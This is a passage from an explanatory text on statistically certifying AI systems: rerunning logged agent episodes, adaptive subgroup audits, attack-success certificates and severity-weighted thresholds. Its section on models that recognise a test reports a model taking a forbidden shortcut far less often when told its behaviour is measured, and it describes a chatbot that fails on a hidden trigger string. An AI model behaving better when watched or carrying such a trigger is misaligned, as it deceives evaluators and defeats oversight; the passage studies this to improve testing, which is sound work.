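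Suppose the operator wants to show that harm occurs in fewer than 5% of episodes under the new gate. A large log is enough to determine the outcomes of 90% of episodes, and harm in these adds 1 percentage point to the overall rate. The overall rate then stays below 5% as long as fewer than 40% of the remaining episodes end in harm. If the true share is 10%, a certification test with θ = 40% takes about 13 reruns. The overall harm rate is then 2%, and a live test of the new gate against the 5% threshold would take about 247 episodes.

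Part of that saving disappears if a rerun from a saved state can behave differently from a live run. If the harm rate might differ by up to 10 percentage points, the tester has to lower the threshold from 40% to 30%, and the test takes about 26 reruns. If it might differ by 30 points, no number of reruns is enough.

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes of an agent working on a command line and evaluated two stricter gates. They would approve a gate only if the data showed a harm rate of 25% or less and a task success rate of 37% or more.

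| | Harm range from the log alone | Estimate with reruns | Live result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | declined |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | approved |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case. With the reruns added, both decisions matched the live ones and took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach them reliably. This comparison excludes the effort of producing the log, which the operator already has.

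The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the new gate. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned tasks more often than predicted from the log. Replacing the model is an even bigger change, and a new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so nothing about it could be determined from the old log.

### Groups that the average hides

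Suppose a model gets every input from one group wrong and every other input right. If the group makes up 2% of inputs, the model's error rate is 2%, and it passes the 5% test after about 247 labels. About five of those labeled inputs are errors, all from the same group, but the test doesn't take group membership into account. The model could also pass if the group made up almost 5% of inputs.

A weak group can also push the average error rate in use over the limit if the test sample underrepresents that group. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions in one language wrong and 1% of all other questions. If that language makes up 2% of the test inputs, the measured error rate is 2.0%. If it makes up 10% of the questions users ask, the error rate in use is 5.9%.

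When testers suspect a weak group, they go looking for it, often with only 10 to 50 cases, and choose each one in light of the previous results. Such a sample is useless for estimating the average error rate, because the tester has deliberately picked hard cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues work out what it does prove. In each round, the auditor picks a group of inputs, draws a random input from it and checks the answer. A group counts as a failure if it makes up at least a chosen share of all inputs and its error rate is over the limit. There are two null hypotheses:

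- The *model's null* is that no such failure exists.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy, by some point within a budget of m samples, will have settled on groups that all fail.

In a breach test, the auditor's wealth measures evidence against the null hypothesis that no available group's error rate exceeds the limit. The auditor can switch groups freely because, under this null, no bet has a positive expected profit.

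Severe failures are quick to prove this way. If the limit is 5% and the auditor bets on a 50% error rate, each error multiplies the wealth by 10, and two in a row are enough to reject. However, an auditor may need many rounds to find the right group, and failed bets reduce the wealth during the search. The best version of the test therefore divides the starting wealth among bettors who begin at different rounds, and adjusts the assumed error rate as results arrive.

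The wealth against the auditor's null comes from the opposite bet, that groups are sound, and the betting starts only at sample m. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that nobody can usefully test this hypothesis earlier, because until then an auditor who will never find a failure can get exactly the same results as one who is about to find one. At a 5% error limit, passing the model then takes at least 59 further samples, so passing always takes longer than the quickest detection of a bad failure. The audit ends when either wealth reaches 20. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so each test can use the full 5% significance level.

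The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated models that were weak in chemistry to varying degrees, with a required accuracy of 85%. Each audit ran 100 times, with at most 250 samples per run. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness far more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could prove the failure in 15 to 25 samples. The fixed plans often passed models that had a failure, because their sampling didn't target the weak group.

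The second experiment tested a real system, a language model that extracts social and living conditions, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The learning auditor had no access to the categories or their accuracy, but it still concentrated on the weak categories and rejected the claim that the system was sound everywhere.

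A pass is harder to interpret, because rejecting the auditor's null shows only that the auditor was not choosing failing groups every time from sample m onwards. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass establishes general robustness if the auditor is certain to converge on a failure whenever one exists, but only as the budget grows without limit. An auditor that draws random inputs and fits a good enough model of the errors eventually meets that condition. The main experiments use a budget of 40 samples, at which this guarantee gives little assurance, and the researchers warn against claiming robustness after a weak audit.

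The definition of a failure allows any group of inputs, including one assembled from the model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and has an overall error rate of 2%. Its errors plus some correct answers form a group of 5% of inputs with a 40% error rate. Such a classifier has no failure at a 5% limit only if its overall error rate is at most 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Few models would qualify, so in practice a pass covers groups that an auditor can recognise from the input.

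### Inputs from someone looking for failures

At an error rate of 0.01%, or one random input in 10,000, a user who sends 10,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one error. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and after finding one that causes an error, may be able to send it again and succeed every time. Consider a chatbot that answers safely unless the prompt contains a certain string of symbols that no ordinary user would type. Its error rate on ordinary prompts is zero, so a test on those prompts could certify it against any threshold above zero, even though anyone who knows the string can make it fail every time.

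Testers can still certify a limit on how often an attack succeeds by applying it to each sampled input. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers. The loss is 1 if the model classifies the original image correctly and the altered image wrongly. The attacker can choose the attack's settings, such as the number of steps, so the null hypothesis is that *at least one* setting from a fixed list succeeds too often. *PROSAC* calculates a p-value for each setting and uses the largest. Each test can run at the full significance level, as with the agent policies that had to stay within two risk limits. A tester with e-values would use the smallest wealth across the settings.

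With a threshold of 10%, a level of 5% and 1,000 images, a model can pass only if the worst attack setting succeeds on at most roughly 8% of them. Across nine models, larger versions withstood the attacks better than smaller ones of the same design. Attacks with access to a model's internal workings did more damage, with smaller alterations, than attacks without it.

Such a certificate covers one named attack, the listed settings and a maximum size of alteration, so a cleverer attack may still succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues don't let the attacker choose the size, because nobody could control the risk if the attacker could alter the image without limit. Their loss ignores images that the model gets wrong without any attack. A classifier that is right only 5% of the time can lose at most that 5% to an attacker, so it would pass the 10% test. The tester therefore has to certify the ordinary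 error rate as well.

### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model responds to an input the same way in testing and in use. Language models can often distinguish the two. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post that its author, peralice, calls very tentative, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. Adding one line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour reduced the share to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. With a 10% threshold, a tester who included that line would certify Fable 5.2 after about 540 runs, even though its rate without the line was more than three times the threshold.

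Evaluations can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. A certificate based on those evaluations would be harder to obtain than it should be. That is the safer mistake, but a tester can't assume that evaluations of the next model will be biased in the same direction.

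METR (2026), an independent evaluator, raised the same concern about the developer's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, warning that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a judge linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the later Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema points out that this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

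A larger sample cannot correct this, because each new test input has the same bias. One partial remedy is to label a random sample of real cases after the model has handled them, so that there is no test for the model to detect. This requires deploying the model first, at least on a small scale, which is unacceptable if a single error could be catastrophic.

### Severity weights and separate thresholds

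Tests based on average loss can account for rare errors and known groups if the tester chooses the right average, but this takes a lot of testing. The loss can include severity, and each group can have its own threshold. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety evaluations as measuring both how severe a harm would be and how prone the model is to cause it.

Suppose a minor error does 1 unit of harm, a severe one does 1,000, and the people responsible accept an average of 0.05 units per decision, equal to the harm from a 5% rate of minor errors. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, so the tester divides everything by 1,000. A severe error then has a loss of 1, a minor one 0.001, and the threshold is 0.005%. Certification takes at least 59,914 samples. A model that makes minor errors 2% of the time and never makes a severe one needs about 100,000, compared with 247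 when all errors count equally. In general, the minimum is about three times the worst possible harm divided by the acceptable average harm. The test can't be used without a known upper limit on harm.

A tester needs fewer test inputs if they know which kinds of input can lead to severe errors. Suppose only questions about drug doses can, and these make up 1% of inputs. An overall limit of 0.005% on severe errors then corresponds to a limit of 0.5% among dose questions. The tester can certify a model that makes no severe errors with 598 dose questions, a hundredth of the number otherwise required. This relies on the assumption that no other question can lead to a severe error, and the 598 answers provide no evidence for that assumption.

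Setting a separate threshold for each group multiplies the number of labels needed by the number of groups. With 50 groups of equal size and a 2% error rate in each, certifying that every group is below 5% takes 50 × 247 = 12,350 labels on average. The tester again doesn't need to split α, unless they want to list which groups passed. A group with a 4% error rate takes about 2,659 labels by itself. The tester also has to identify an input's group before labelling it. Otherwise, getting 247 labels from a group that makes up 2% of inputs means labelling about 12,350 random inputs.

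The number of groups grows quickly when each group combines several traits. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations, which would take about 253,000 labels at the same rate, and some combinations may hardly ever occur. A sensible compromise is to certify the few groups where errors would do most harm and use an adaptive auditor to search the rest.

Neither remedy protects against an attacker, because an attacker's inputs come from outside the population and groups the tester sampled. The tester can treat each known attack as another group with its own threshold, which takes at least 59 attacked inputs per attack for a 5% threshold, but this doesn't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.
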